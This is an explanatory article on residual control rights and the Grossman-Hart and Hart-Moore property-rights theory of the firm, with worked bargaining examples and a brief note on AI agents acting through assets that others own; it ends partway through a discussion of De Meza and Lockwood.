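# Residual control rights and the property-rights theory of the firm, with its application to AI agents

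## What a residual control right is

A residual control right is the right to decide every use of an asset that no contract or law has assigned to someone. In 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart equated this right with ownership and built a theory on it, now called the property-rights theory of the firm. The theory aims to explain who should own which assets, and so why one business buys its supplier while another keeps dealing with its supplier by contract. Hart received the 2016 Nobel memorial prize in economics for the work that began with this theory.

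Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, illustrate the right with a publisher and a printer. The two sign a contract for a particular number of copies of a book. Later the publisher learns something that makes another print run profitable, but the contract has no provision for one. The owner of the printing press decides whether to print more. If the printer owns it, the printer may agree, refuse or name a price. If the publisher owned the press and paid the printer to operate it, the publisher would decide.

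Whichever party has the right to decide, the two can still negotiate, and Grossman and Hart assume they will agree on terms for a print run that both can see is profitable. Ownership affects those terms because a printer who can refuse the run if talks fail will get more of the profit than one who cannot. Their formal model is based on this effect on bargaining.

### The working vocabulary

The publisher's agreement is an incomplete contract, meaning that it does not specify what to do in every situation that may arise. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete. Hart (2017) observes in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that lawyers knew this long before economic theorists took notice. Coase (1937) had already given one reason in *The Nature of the Firm*. The longer a supply contract runs, the harder it is for the buyer to forecast what the supplier should do, so the parties agree on general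 terms and leave the details for later. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, attributes the gaps to the limits of human foresight and reasoning, and concludes that all complex contracts are incomplete.

A specific right over an asset is one that a contract names and gives to someone. The publisher has a specific right to the agreed number of copies. A specific right can carry a lot of discretion. Hart recalls that he and Grossman first tried to explain the difference between a firm and a contract in terms of authority, and got stuck on the case of a buyer who may order any quantity at prices from an agreed schedule. That buyer makes an important decision, perhaps every week, but holds only a specific right because the contract names the decision and gives it to the buyer.

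A contract may not list every right over an asset because listing them all can cost too much. Grossman and Hart give the example of a power plant that stands next to a coal mine and burns its coal. A contract could sensibly give the plant any one specific right, such as the right to direct which part of the mine the coal comes from. But a mine has many aspects, each of which may matter in a different contingency, and the cost of listing them mounts. At some point it is cheaper for one party to buy all the rights that the contract doesn't list. Grossman and Hart define ownership as the purchase of these residual rights.

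Something is non-contractible if it is impossible or too costly to write into an enforceable contract. Hart's example is the purity of the coal. When the plant and the mine first sign, there are too many potential impurities to provide for each one. Ten years later, they know that ash is the one that matters and could easily write a clause about it. The theory needs purity to be non-contractible at first and contractible later. If the parties could write the clause at the start, nobody would have to hold a residual right over purity, and if they could not write it even later, they would have nothing definite to bargain about.

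A fact is verifiable if a party can prove it to a court, not merely observe it. The manager of the power plant may see that the mine's manager works hard and still have no evidence a judge could use, so a bonus for hard work would be unenforceable. Whatever the parties cannot verify is therefore non-contractible. Some things that could be verified are also non-contractible, because no one can describe them in advance.

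The power plant's decision to build beside this mine is a relationship-specific investment, meaning money or effort that is worth more inside one relationship than outside it. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give a numerical example in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. A publisher pays the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to operate and $4,000 a day in fixed costs, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is installed, the next-best publisher would pay $3,500 a day. The first publisher can therefore cut its offer to a little over $3,500 and the owner will still do better to accept, which puts $2,000 a day at risk. Without a second publisher nearby, the amount at risk rises to $3,000 a day, because the press would earn only $1,000 a day after operating costs if it were moved elsewhere.

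Economists call this hold-up, which means using a partner's sunk investment to extract better terms. The press owner can also hold up the publisher. An owner who knows that the publisher has no other press within reach can invent breakdowns and unusual maintenance costs to get better terms.

Klein and colleagues mostly have in mind a partner who goes back on the deal, but Hart's coal mine may be entirely within its rights. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig and the contract does not forbid it, so the mine may be free to supply that coal and ask the power plant for a high price to switch. Hart's case matters most for residual control, because a court that enforced the contract to the letter would give the plant no relief.

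The value of a residual right depends on the other party's alternatives. Klein and colleagues note that newspaper publishers, unlike book publishers, generally own their presses, because book publishers can wait and can use a press anywhere in the United States. By that reasoning, the printer in Grossman and Hart's example has the right to refuse a second run but might not be able to charge much to waive that right.

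### Income, possession and authority

Residual control is different from residual income, which is what is left of an asset's earnings after all agreed payments. In Hart's example, the coal mine needs money to modernise and offers an investor a share of its future profit but no vote. The investor then has a claim on residual income but no control. The manager can pay herself a large salary, reinvest profits instead of paying dividends, or stay in her job when someone else would do it better, and the contract is unlikely to cover all of this. Grossman and Hart similarly argue that an investor who foresees such diversion may withhold funds unless the manager also gives up some control.

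Coase had already separated pay from control. The economist Frank Knight thought a firm was marked by one person guaranteeing the others fixed incomes and keeping what remains. Coase thought this irrelevant, because an entrepreneur may sell his services to another for a fixed sum while paying his own employees mainly a share of the profits. Grossman and Hart use the example of shoemaking in the eighteenth century, when much of the work of sewing the upper and lower halves together moved from workers' homes to factories. Even if workers earned the same piece rate in both places, Grossman and Hart consider the factory more integrated because its owner had the machines.

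Physical possession of an asset does not determine who has residual control over it. Coase mentions that a weaver in the Lancashire cotton industry could rent shop-room and power. Suppose the lease lets the weaver use the room for weaving and leaves every other use to the landlord. If the weaver also wants to dye cloth there, the landlord decides, even if he has not visited the room in years. Suppose instead that the lease gives the weaver every use it does not forbid. The weaver then has residual control until the lease ends, while the landlord receives rent and can expect to get the room back.

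Residual control over an asset is most easily confused with authority over a person, because economists had used such authority to explain firms. In Coase's account, an employee agrees to obey an entrepreneur's directions within certain limits. Grossman and Hart do not deny this, and they allow that an employer typically holds many residual rights over an employee's actions, while an outside contractor keeps those rights himself. But control over a person's actions differs from control over an asset, as the insurance business shows. Some American insurers sell through both employees and independent contractors, who may own their own offices. In both cases the company owns the list of policyholders, and an agent who leaves cannot take the clients along. Other agents own their lists and may move a client to a rival insurer. Grossman and Hart consider the important distinction to be whether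 agents own the list, regardless of their employment status.

The reverse case is a law firm with one lawyer and one client. If the client buys the firm, the lawyer becomes an employee, but the client may be no better able to get a special service out of him than before, because the lawyer's skill and knowledge were never among the firm's assets. Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, states the general principle that a person's skill and knowledge are inalienably his own, so power over people has to be gained indirectly, by controlling things they need.

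Luigi Zingales, in a lecture honouring Hart, shows how that indirect power works. A passenger who gives up flying with United Airlines deprives its staff of nothing they have specialised in using. A chief executive who dismisses a United pilot cuts her off from the aircraft and the organisation that her skills fit. Both have "fired" somebody, but only the chief executive controls assets that make the pilot worth more inside the company than outside it. (Even the recognised right to decide may not bring effective control of the decision, a difference that economists mark with the terms formal authority and real authority.)

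### What changes when a supplier becomes an employee

Grossman and Hart introduced the concept of residual control rights to answer a question that earlier work on the firm had left open. Coase had asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production, and answered that using the market has costs. Someone has to discover the prices and negotiate each exchange, whereas a firm can replace a series of bargains with a single employment contract.

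Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, and Klein and colleagues explained why those costs can become severe. After a relationship-specific investment, buyer and seller depend on each other, and each has a reason to haggle over the gain from adapting whenever circumstances change. Williamson says a general promise to behave responsibly would be enough if people were reliably honest. He expects the parties to bring the most specialised transactions under one owner because people are not reliably honest and no court can enforce so vague a promise. The owner can then adapt without renegotiating, and Williamson thinks it reasonable to presume that the combined business will maximise joint profit.

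Grossman and Hart object to that last step. They see no reason why a self-interested supplier would become less so once a merger puts him on a salary. As Moore puts it, calling him an employee cures nothing. Klein and colleagues had partly conceded the point in a footnote, where they say that integration (bringing two firms' assets under one owner) does not completely avoid contracting problems.

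To press the objection, Grossman and Hart imagine that firm A buys its supplier B and keeps B's old owner on as manager. A sets an internal price for B's goods equal to the old contract price, and pays the manager whatever profit B makes. Nobody appears to have lost anything, and A can now intervene wherever that would help. If this worked, a merger could never do harm, and it would be hard to explain why the economy does not consist of a single firm. Coase's explanation was that one owner can manage only so much, but Grossman and Hart answer that the owner could hire another manager.

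They also assume that a merger changes only who decides about things the contract leaves out, which rules out some easy explanations. In their theory, a merger reveals no new information, because an owner who can audit a subsidiary could have arranged by contract to audit a separate company, and it does not make any clause cheaper to write.

A's scheme fails because A would have to promise to leave B alone except when intervention benefits them both. A cannot make that promise binding, since residual rights are the powers that nobody managed to specify in advance. In Hart's example, a manager who owns her mine can put a good idea into effect and keep the benefit. Once the power plant owns the mine, she needs permission, and the new owner can demand part of the gain, so she has less reason to come up with ideas. The transfer gives the plant control by taking it from the manager, so the benefits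 and costs of integration have the same source. Moore regards this as the real novelty of the 1986 paper, since earlier writers had attributed the costs to a separate source, such as bureaucracy or overstretched managers.

The assumption about information is strong, and Grossman and Hart qualify it themselves. They note that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, in which case ownership does affect who knows what. Their criticism of Williamson also leaves much of his account intact. He was surely right that a single owner can adapt without asking the other side, but he did not explain what the other side gives up when that happens.

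### What an owner does not control

Grossman and Hart say that an owner's control is never absolute, and they describe what can limit it. A firm may be unable to sell a machine without the consent of lenders who hold it as collateral. It may have given another firm specific authority over the machine under an earlier contract. The government, or anyone else with enough force, may have taken some of the rights away. In a corporation, the shareholders have control as a group and delegate it to a board of directors.

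The printer therefore decides everything about the press that contracts and the law leave open. His bank may have a say in whether he sells it, another customer may have booked it for the week in question, and a local law may forbid him to run it at night. He does not have to point to a clause to justify any other use, but anyone who wants to stop him does. An owner who had signed away every use that mattered would keep little more than the title. Grossman and Hart virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control, so they would hardly call that ownership.

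The same question arises for AI agents, which are software systems built on AI models that take many steps and use tools to carry out a job. They act through assets that other parties own. An agent that arranges a company's travel might send email from an account on an outside platform, log in to booking sites with the company's passwords, spend from the company's budget and run on a model provider's computers. Instructions and contracts settle some uses of each asset and leave others open, and different parties may have the right to decide the open uses of the email account and of the money.

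## How ownership changes bargaining and investment

The right to decide the uses of an asset that a contract leaves open affects what people do long before those uses come up. A power plant manager who expects to pay heavily for clean coal in ten years may choose a different boiler today. Grossman and Hart built their model around this effect. It has two firms, which could be the power plant (firm 1) and the coal mine next door (firm 2), and each firm's manager receives the firm's whole return.

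### The order of events

At the start, the two managers sign a contract. They cannot yet describe how the boiler and the mine should run in every future situation, so the contract only assigns ownership of each firm's assets and sets a payment from one manager to the other.

Soon afterwards, each manager makes a relationship-specific investment without coordinating with the other. The plant's manager might install a boiler that suits this mine's coal, and the mine's manager might work out a better way to dig it. In the model, a₁ and a₂ denote these investments.

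Later, both managers learn that ash is the impurity that matters, and someone has to decide how to run the assets. The decisions about the plant, q₁, include whether to modify the boiler so that it can burn high-ash coal. The decisions about the mine, q₂, include which deposit the coal comes from. The managers can now describe these decisions in a contract, so they can renegotiate, and an owner may give up the right to decide in return for a payment.

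Each manager ends up with a benefit of

Bᵢ[aᵢ, φᵢ(q₁, q₂)]

where i is 1 for the plant and 2 for the mine. The term φᵢ (phi) reduces all the operating decisions to one measure of how well they suit manager i, and the benefit rises with it. High-ash coal means a low φ₁ and a high φ₂, because it is expensive to burn and cheap to dig. The benefit is net of the cost of the manager's own investment. The other manager's investment does not appear in it.

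Grossman and Hart assume that the first contract cannot cover the investments, the operating decisions or the benefits. They think of the benefits as things like perquisites and saved effort, which never show up in a firm's accounts. If the contract could cover any one of the three, ownership would not matter. For instance, if the managers could fix the operating decisions from the start, they would have nothing left to bargain over and each would invest the right amount. In Hart's example about investments, a contract could require the plant to locate next to the mine and pay it upfront to compensate for later hold-up. But the contract might still be unable to specify whether the plant must install a boiler that burns this mine's coal efficiently.

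Grossman and Hart admit that it is very strong to assume that nothing at all is contractible, since a buyer and seller can surely agree at least on a quantity. They are confident that some version of their results would hold with partial contracts, but they did not prove it. (Economists also dispute whether managers as rational as these would leave their contract so incomplete.)

### Why failed talks matter if talks never fail

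A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if bargaining fails. In the coal example, it is what each manager would get if the owners ran the plant and the mine to suit themselves.

In the model, the managers have the same information and can negotiate at no cost, so they always agree on the operating decisions that maximise their joint benefit, whoever owns the assets. Ownership affects only how they share that benefit. Grossman and Hart assume that each manager gets his disagreement payoff plus half of what the two gain by agreeing.

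An invented example shows how this affects investment. Suppose a specially fitted boiler is worth $10 million to the plant if the mine sends low-ash coal, but only $2 million if it sends high-ash coal. The mine is independent and would send high-ash coal if talks failed. Installing the boiler therefore adds $2 million to the plant's disagreement payoff and $10 million to the joint benefit under agreement. The plant keeps the $2 million and half of the remaining $8 million, for a total of $6 million. If the boiler costs $7 million, the plant won't install it, even though both managers know that they would agree on low-ash coal and that the boiler would then be worth $10 million.

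The general condition has the same form. Manager i stops investing when

½ ∂Bᵢ/∂aᵢ [aᵢ, φᵢ(if talks fail)] + ½ ∂Bᵢ/∂aᵢ [aᵢ, φᵢ(as agreed)] = 0

The expression ∂Bᵢ/∂aᵢ is the extra net benefit from a little more investment. In choosing how much to invest, manager i gives half the weight to its value if talks fail and half to its value under agreement. The best investment for the two managers jointly is the one at which its value under agreement is zero. No other effects of the investment need to be counted, because it does not change the other manager's disagreement payoff, and although it may slightly change the operating decisions the two agree on, those decisions already maximise the joint benefit, so a small change in them does not affect that benefit.

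A manager deciding how much to invest gives half the weight to what would happen if talks broke down, even though they never do. This is because each manager's share depends on what he could fall back on, and he can improve his fallback by investing in things that would be useful without an agreement. The plant in the example receives all of the part of the boiler's value that would survive a breakdown in talks, but only half of the rest.

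So hold-up does not always distort investment. Suppose the boiler were worth $10 million with either kind of coal. The mine could still charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal, which would leave the plant poorer. But the plant would keep the whole $10 million from the boiler, so it would still install the boiler. In this model, a partner's bargaining power distorts an investment only if the investment's value depends on decisions the partner controls.

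### Separate ownership, or control by one firm

A change of ownership changes who would make the operating decisions if talks failed. Grossman and Hart compare three arrangements. (They set aside a fourth, in which each manager owns the other's firm, because it would probably do worse than separate ownership.)

Under separate ownership, each manager would decide for his own firm without regard to the other. The mine's manager would send high-ash coal, and the plant's manager would run the boiler in whatever way suited the plant. The result could easily be worse for both managers than the one they agree on, so both have a reason to invest less than they should.

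When the plant owns the mine, the plant's manager would make both sets of decisions if talks failed, and he would order low-ash coal. The boiler is now worth $10 million to the plant with or without an agreement, so the plant installs it for $7 million. But what the mine's manager would get if talks failed depends on decisions the plant's manager would make in his own interest. Her way of digging more cheaply may be worth little to her if he can send her to another deposit, so she invests too little.

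If the mine owns the plant, the mine's manager can order the plant to modify its boiler to accept high-ash coal. She has a strong incentive to improve her digging, but the plant's manager has little incentive to spend money on a boiler that she can have altered. Hart stresses that the outcome would be different if the plant bought the mine. The firms would still merge, but the plant's manager would hold the residual control rights.

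An owner of both firms may also invest too much. Suppose the mine has a seam of exceptionally pure coal that is miserable to work, and the boiler would be worth $14 million to the plant with this coal. The managers would never agree to use the seam, because the trouble to the mine's manager outweighs the advantage to the plant. But if the plant owns the mine, the plant's manager can order her to use the seam if talks fail. He therefore gives equal weight to the boiler's $14 million value if talks fail and its $10 million value if they agree. He would pay up to $12 million for a boiler that will actually be worth $10 million.

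Grossman and Hart prove the general result by assuming that an investment's marginal benefit is high whenever its total benefit is high. The firm in control then overinvests and the other underinvests. They also assume, for simplicity, that the best operating decisions do not depend on how much anyone invested, which they call a strong assumption.

The overinvestment depends on the mine manager's benefits being hers alone. If the plant could replace her with someone equally skilled and take over her benefit, the plant itself would bear the loss from working the awkward seam, so it would no longer gain by threatening to work it. If the plant cannot replace her in this way, Grossman and Hart cannot be sure that it should own the mine, even if her investment is irrelevant.

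One arrangement comes close to the ideal when the owner's choice after failed talks would be nearly the same as the agreed choice. Proposition 1 of the paper gives three such cases:

- Each manager cares mainly about the decisions in his or her own firm. Separate ownership is then nearly ideal.
- The mine's manager hardly cares about the operating decisions in either firm. The plant should own both.
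- The plant's manager hardly cares about them. The mine should own both.

In the second case, all the deposits are about equally easy to dig. The mine's manager loses almost nothing if the plant's manager chooses the deposit, and the plant's manager will choose the one that both would have agreed on. If the mine's manager had the right to choose, she might pick the high-ash deposit to save a trivial amount, and the plant's manager would hesitate to invest in the boiler. Under the same proposition, a manager who can run both firms alone without any loss of efficiency should own both, because nobody else's investment could suffer.

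Proposition 1 does not give the size of the loss from the wrong arrangement. The loss might be zero, as with the boiler that works equally well with any coal, but Grossman and Hart say it is easy to construct examples in which it is extremely large.

Usually both managers care about the same decisions and every arrangement distorts someone's investment, so the parties want the arrangement with the smallest total loss. Control by the plant's manager is attractive if the plant's investment matters much more than the mine's and the manager would not overinvest too badly. If both investments matter, moderate investment by each manager may be better, and separate ownership gives both some bargaining power.

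### A worked example with one asset

A simple numerical example shows the trade-off. Suppose the mine is the only asset whose ownership is in question. Party 1 manages the power plant and party 2 manages the mine. Each can invest any amount x at a cost of x²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If they reach an agreement, each unit of party 1's investment is worth 12 and each unit of party 2's is worth 8. If talks fail, the mine's owner gets half of that value from his or her own investment and the other party gets nothing.

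Suppose party 1 owns the mine. An extra unit of his investment is worth 12 to him if the parties agree and 6 if talks fail. He gives each outcome half the weight, so he values the unit at 9. For both parties, the marginal cost of investment equals the number of units already invested, so he stops at 9 units. An extra unit of party 2's investment is worth 8 to her under agreement and nothing if talks fail. She weights the outcomes the same way, so she values the unit at 4 and stops at 4 units. Their investments produce 12 × 9 + 8 × 4 = 140 and cost 40.5 + 8 = 48.5, leaving a surplus of 91.5.

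If party 2 owns the mine, each unit she invests adds 8 in value if the parties reach a deal and 4 if they don't. She weighs the two equally and invests 6 units. Each unit party 1 invests adds 12 with a deal and nothing without one, so he also invests 6. Together their investments produce 120 and cost 36, leaving 84.

| Who owns the mine | Party 1 invests | Party 2 invests | Total after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
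| Party 1 | 9 | 4 | 91.5 |
| Party 2 | 6 | 6 | 84 |
| Ideal investment | 12 | 8 | 104 |

Party 1 should therefore own the mine, because his investment is worth more per unit. His ownership makes him invest 3 units more, which raises the total by 13.5, and makes party 2 invest 2 units less, which lowers it by 6. The total is below 104 under either arrangement.

The parties have a reason to reach the better arrangement by themselves. If party 2 starts out as the owner and keeps the mine, she ends up with 54 and party 1 with 30. If she sells it to party 1, she ends up with 35 and he with 56.5, before counting the price of the mine. So she will sell for anything above 19, and he will pay anything up to 26.5.

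Overinvestment cannot arise in this version. Each unit of investment is worth less if talks fail than if the parties agree, so the average of the two values is below the value under agreement. Nothing in the example, such as the awkward seam, makes the owner's investment worth more when talks fail.

The answer also depends on the equal split. Grossman and Hart say their results will extend to many other ways of dividing the gain, and an unequal split would still leave both parties investing too little here, but it can change who should own the mine. If party 1 could get 90 per cent of the gain from agreement, ownership by party 1 would yield 77.9 and ownership by party 2 would yield 96.8. Party 1 would then have a strong reason to invest even without owning the mine, so giving it to party 2 would do more good. In this example the best owner changes once party 1's share passes 60 per cent.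 The rule "Give the asset to whoever makes the more important investment" therefore applies when the parties bargain on roughly equal terms.

### Why an owner cannot promise to intervene only when it helps

If both parties could invest as much as they do when they own the mine, party 1 would invest 9 units and party 2 would invest 6. The total would be 97.5, higher than under either kind of ownership. But they can't both invest that much, because only one of them can keep the mine if talks fail.

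A buyer can still try to get both sets of incentives by promising to intervene selectively, as firm A would have had to promise its supplier B. The power plant would buy the mine, leave the mine's manager alone in ordinary years, and step in only over something like the ash. The economist Peter Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, credits Williamson with asking the general question of why a large firm cannot make the same promise to any number of projects.

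Like A, the plant cannot bind itself, because it would have to name powers that nobody could specify in advance. A general clause allowing only helpful interventions would not solve the problem, because a court would have to decide whether an intervention had helped, and in the model the court cannot observe the benefits to either manager.

The promise is harder to believe because the plant's incentives change once the mine's manager has done the work. Before she has spent any effort on new methods, the plant benefits if she expects a full reward. Once she has a good idea, her effort is sunk, and the plant gains by charging for permission to use it. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, Hart mentions a harsher possibility, in which the plant fires the manager and uses the idea anyway.

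Giving the manager all of the mine's profit would not fix her incentives if the plant kept control. Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, explains why with the example of a machine whose return depends entirely on one operator's effort. An outside owner can use the machine to help his other business, so part of the return never appears in the machine's recorded profit. If the plant could divert a fifth of the mine's return in this way, a manager who received all the recorded profit would get 80 cents for each extra dollar of return. She would stop working when another dollar's worth of effort would still produce $1.25 of return.

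The contract can't make up the difference by paying her 125 per cent of the profit, because she could then put her own money into the mine's accounts and collect $1.25 for every dollar. If she owned the mine, nobody could divert the return, and a right to all the profit would give her the correct incentive. Hart says that an outside owner would do equally well under a complete contract, because a clause could forbid the diversion. The pay scheme and the promise both fail because the parties cannot list in advance all the ways an owner might use the asset.

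Reputation could make the promise more credible. A company that regularly buys suppliers may leave their managers alone because it wants the next supplier to sell. Grossman and Hart treat the relationship as a single event but acknowledge that repeated dealings may change the incentives to integrate. They reply that reputation also helps separate firms keep informal agreements, so it is unclear why it should favour one pattern of ownership over another. This seems right but incomplete, because it leaves their argument against selective intervention strongest for parties who will deal only once.

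### What the model takes for granted

The plant always gets the right coal in the end because renegotiation is costless. If talks are expensive or can break down, the mine may go on sending high-ash coal even though both sides would do better with a deal. Grossman and Hart point out that control then affects the size of the gain as well as its division, even if nobody has invested. Most of Williamson's work is about such failures. Hart came to see their absence from the model as a significant limitation, because he is convinced by the older argument that firms exist at least partly to avoid this kind of waste.

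Symmetric information also helps the managers agree. Suppose only the mine's manager knows how much it costs to dig low-ash coal. She can exaggerate the cost to get a better price, and the plant's manager may refuse a price worth accepting. They would then sometimes miss a worthwhile deal, so inefficiency would no longer be limited to their investments. Later theorists have studied this case, including Schmitz (2017) in *Asymmetric information and the property rights approach*.

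The managers must also have enough money to pay each other. In the worked example, party 1 has to pay at least 19 for the mine. If he has less than that and cannot borrow the rest, party 2 keeps the mine and the total stays at 84. A shortage of money can also prevent a good decision later. Hart describes a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which an investor with control pursues profit so ruthlessly that he destroys what the manager values about her job. She would like to pay him to stop, but she can't afford to. If the manager had control instead, she might pursue her own satisfaction at the expense of profit, and the investor might refuse to fund the project at all.

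Finally, an owner must be able to get his orders carried out. Grossman and Hart assume that the operating decisions require no special skill and that many subordinates could implement them, so none of them can refuse or argue about terms. The plant can then buy the mine and replace a manager who will not dig where she is told. If she is the only person who can run the mine, the plant is in much the same position as the client who bought his lawyer's firm, and she can demand a huge rise in salary for switching to low-ash coal. In intermediate cases, the owner controls some of the operating decisions and the manager keeps the rest because nobody else could make them. The more decisions she keeps, the less it matters who owns the mine. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) takes up the much larger question of who can replace whom when there are several assets and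 many workers.

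## Which assets belong together, and with whom

Most people who work in a firm own none of its assets, but their skills may be worth little without access to those assets. Grossman and Hart's model has only two managers, so it cannot show how a change of owner affects an employee. Hart and Moore extend the model to any number of people and assets.

They also narrow ownership to a single right, the right to keep other people away from the asset. The owner of a building decides who can enter it, and the owner of an insurer's client list decides who can see it. If the power plant owns the coal mine, it can shut out one miner and keep the others. If it only buys coal, it can stop dealing with the mine, but then it loses the manager, the miners and the mine all at once.

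In this version of the theory, people invest in their own skills. The machines and buildings already exist, and the only question is who owns them. As in the 1986 model, no contract can cover the investments or the later trade, and the parties always reach the agreement that is best for them jointly.

### The chef, the skipper and the tycoon

Hart and Moore introduce their results with the example of a luxury yacht. A tycoon entertains on board, and nobody else can afford to fly to these waters. For 100, the chef can learn a cuisine that makes the service worth 240 to the tycoon. The skill is useless elsewhere because no other yacht is cruising nearby. The yacht also has a skipper, whom the chef and the tycoon could easily replace.

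The chef ought to learn the cuisine, since it costs him 100 and is worth 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef won't learn it. He would need the skipper's permission to use the galley and the tycoon as a customer, so the three would split the 240 equally and he would get only 80. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to reach agreement only with him. The two split the 240, so the chef gets 120 and learns the cuisine. He would also get 120 if he owned the yacht.

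Suppose the skipper can also make an investment. Studying the history of the local islands and planning a better itinerary would cost him 100 and add another 240. Hart and Moore treat the two gains as separate. By the same reasoning, the skipper will do the work if he or the tycoon owns the yacht, but not if the chef does. Both men invest only if the tycoon owns it. Their investments then yield 480 at a cost of 200, compared with 240 at a cost of 100 if the chef is the owner.

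So the best owner may be someone who invests nothing. The tycoon should own the yacht because the others need his agreement anyway. Giving it to anyone else would only mean that someone has to negotiate with one more person.

### How the Shapley value divides the gains

With three or more parties, some may be able to do part of the business without the rest, so an equal split is no longer an obvious rule. Hart and Moore use the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory that treats the parties as arriving one at a time. A party's Shapley value is the amount its arrival adds to what those present can earn with the assets they control, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

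Three people can arrive in six orders. The table gives the person whose arrival makes the chef's 240 available.

| Order of arrival | If the skipper owns the yacht | If the tycoon owns the yacht |
|---|---|---|
| Chef, skipper, tycoon | Tycoon | Tycoon |
| Chef, tycoon, skipper | Skipper | Tycoon |
| Skipper, chef, tycoon | Tycoon | Tycoon |
| Skipper, tycoon, chef | Chef | Chef |
| Tycoon, chef, skipper | Skipper | Chef |
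| Tycoon, skipper, chef | Chef | Chef |

In Hart and Moore's example, the chef adds the 240 in two of the six orders of arrival if the skipper owns the yacht, so his average is 80. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef adds the 240 in three of the six, so his average is 120. The orders are only a way of calculating shares in an agreement that everyone joins.

In symbols, party i receives

Bᵢ = Σ p(S) [v(S) − v(S without i)], with p(S) = (s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!

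where the sum covers every group S that includes party i, v(S) is what the group can earn with the assets it controls, s is the size of the group and n is the total number of parties. With two parties, the formula gives each of them its disagreement payoff plus half the gain from agreeing, which is the rule Grossman and Hart used.

Each person invests until the cost of a little more investment equals the average amount it adds to his or her share. Hart and Moore assume that the marginal return on an investment never falls when people or assets are added. Under this assumption, everyone invests too little because part of the return always goes to someone else, and the overinvestment that was possible in the 1986 model cannot occur. A change of ownership is therefore an improvement if it strengthens somebody's incentive to invest and weakens nobody's. Hart and Moore derive their main results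 by looking for such changes.

### Complementary assets

Suppose the yacht consists of a galley and a hull, each useless without the other. Other customers can now use the yacht, so the chef and the skipper no longer need the tycoon to benefit from their investments. The tycoon can also make an investment, perhaps by planning how much to entertain in the coming year. Each of the three investments is worth 240.

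If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, each needs the other's consent and expects 120 from his own investment. The tycoon needs the consent of both and expects 80. If the chef owns the whole yacht, he expects 240, because he needs nobody's consent. The skipper still needs the chef's consent, so he still expects 120. The tycoon now needs only the chef's consent, so he expects 120 as well. If the tycoon's investment costs 100, he will make it only under single ownership.

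The same reasoning applies to any two strictly complementary assets. If a group that controls one also gets the other, its members' investments may become more valuable. The people who lose the second asset couldn't use it without the first anyway, so their incentives don't change. Hart and Moore list many pairs that normally have one owner, such as a lock and its key, a railway's track and its rolling stock, and the two ends of a pipeline. The argument doesn't determine who that owner should be.

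Unrelated assets should have separate owners. Someone who neither invests nor contributes anything hard to replace, like the skipper in the first version of the yacht example, should not have control, because he would take a share of the gains and so weaken everyone else's incentives. Hart and Moore suggest that these two results could explain why firms grow up to a point and then stop. A growing firm at first brings together assets that need each other, but eventually it puts a central owner in charge of managers whose work is unrelated to his.

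### Indispensable people

A person is indispensable to an asset if, without that person's participation, the asset adds nothing to the value of anyone else's investment. Hart and Moore show that such a person should own the asset. If the tycoon receives the yacht, any group that includes him can use it. Groups without him lose access to it, but it was worth nothing to them because they had no customer. Everyone's incentive to invest is therefore at least as strong as before.

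If everyone is indispensable to every asset, ownership makes no difference, because no group smaller than the whole can do anything useful. Hart and Moore think this case is extreme, and that it is more realistic for a business to have several key people and be able to cope without a few of them.

How a merger affects employees also depends on who is indispensable. Suppose the power plant buys the coal mine. If the mine's manager is easy to replace, the miners can now get access to both the mine and the plant from one owner, so they have more reason to learn skills suited to both. If the manager is indispensable, the miners need the new owner's consent to enter the mine and the manager's cooperation to do anything useful there. Before the merger, the manager could give them both, so they now have less reason to invest in their skills.

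Hart and Moore point out that ownership by the indispensable person has a drawback when people choose what kind of skill to learn as well as how much. Suppose the chef could learn either a cuisine that suits only the tycoon or one that works best when a third party also takes part. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef gives some weight to what he and the tycoon could do without the third party, and he may learn the wrong cuisine. If the third party owns it, the chef can achieve nothing unless all three take part, so he chooses the cuisine that suits them all.

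### The cost of a veto

Hart and Moore find that no more than one person should have a veto over the use of an asset. Suppose the chef and the tycoon both have a veto over the yacht. The chef still expects 120 from his cuisine, because he needed the tycoon anyway. But the skipper now needs the consent of both to benefit from his study of the islands, so his expected return falls from 120 to 80 and he gives up the project. If all three have a veto, the chef also expects only 80, and neither he nor the skipper invests.

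If two people can each veto the use of an asset, no group that includes only one of them can use it. Removing one veto lets some of these groups use the asset, and every group that could use it before still can.

Majority voting avoids this defect. If more than half of a group of key people must take part before an asset is productive, Hart and Moore show that the group should control it by simple majority. Any majority can then use the asset, and a minority couldn't have done much with it. This could explain professional partnerships. In Hart and Moore's model, shared control is also best for an oil pipeline that serves several refineries if the refineries' investments matter and the pipeline operator's do not. In practice, refineries do own pipelines jointly, with shares that depend on how much they use them.

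The veto result holds for investments in a person's own skills. Hart and Moore mention that it may fail when two people build a machine to sell. If one of them will own it, the other has no reason to work on it, so they may do better to own it jointly and split the price. Long relationships may be another exception. Blonski and Herbold, in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, find conditions under which joint ownership gives patient partners the best incentives to cooperate, especially if it is costly to reassign the assets later.

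### When ownership weakens incentives

Hart and Moore believe their results do not depend on the exact formula for dividing the gains. In simple cases such as the yacht, where each person either invests or doesn't, they need only assume that a person's share falls as more people have to agree. But they also assume that an owner's alternatives raise his share in the way the Shapley value implies. Two papers questioned this assumption in 1998.

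De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, distinguish between two kinds of alternative to an agreement. Suppose a skipper can earn 50 by taking ordinary guests. If he can keep doing so while he negotiates with the chef, he can hold out for the 50 plus half of the gain from agreement. But if taking the guests would end the talks for good, the two would split the joint revenue equally, unless half of it came to less than 50. In that case the chef would have to offer him exactly 50 to keep him.

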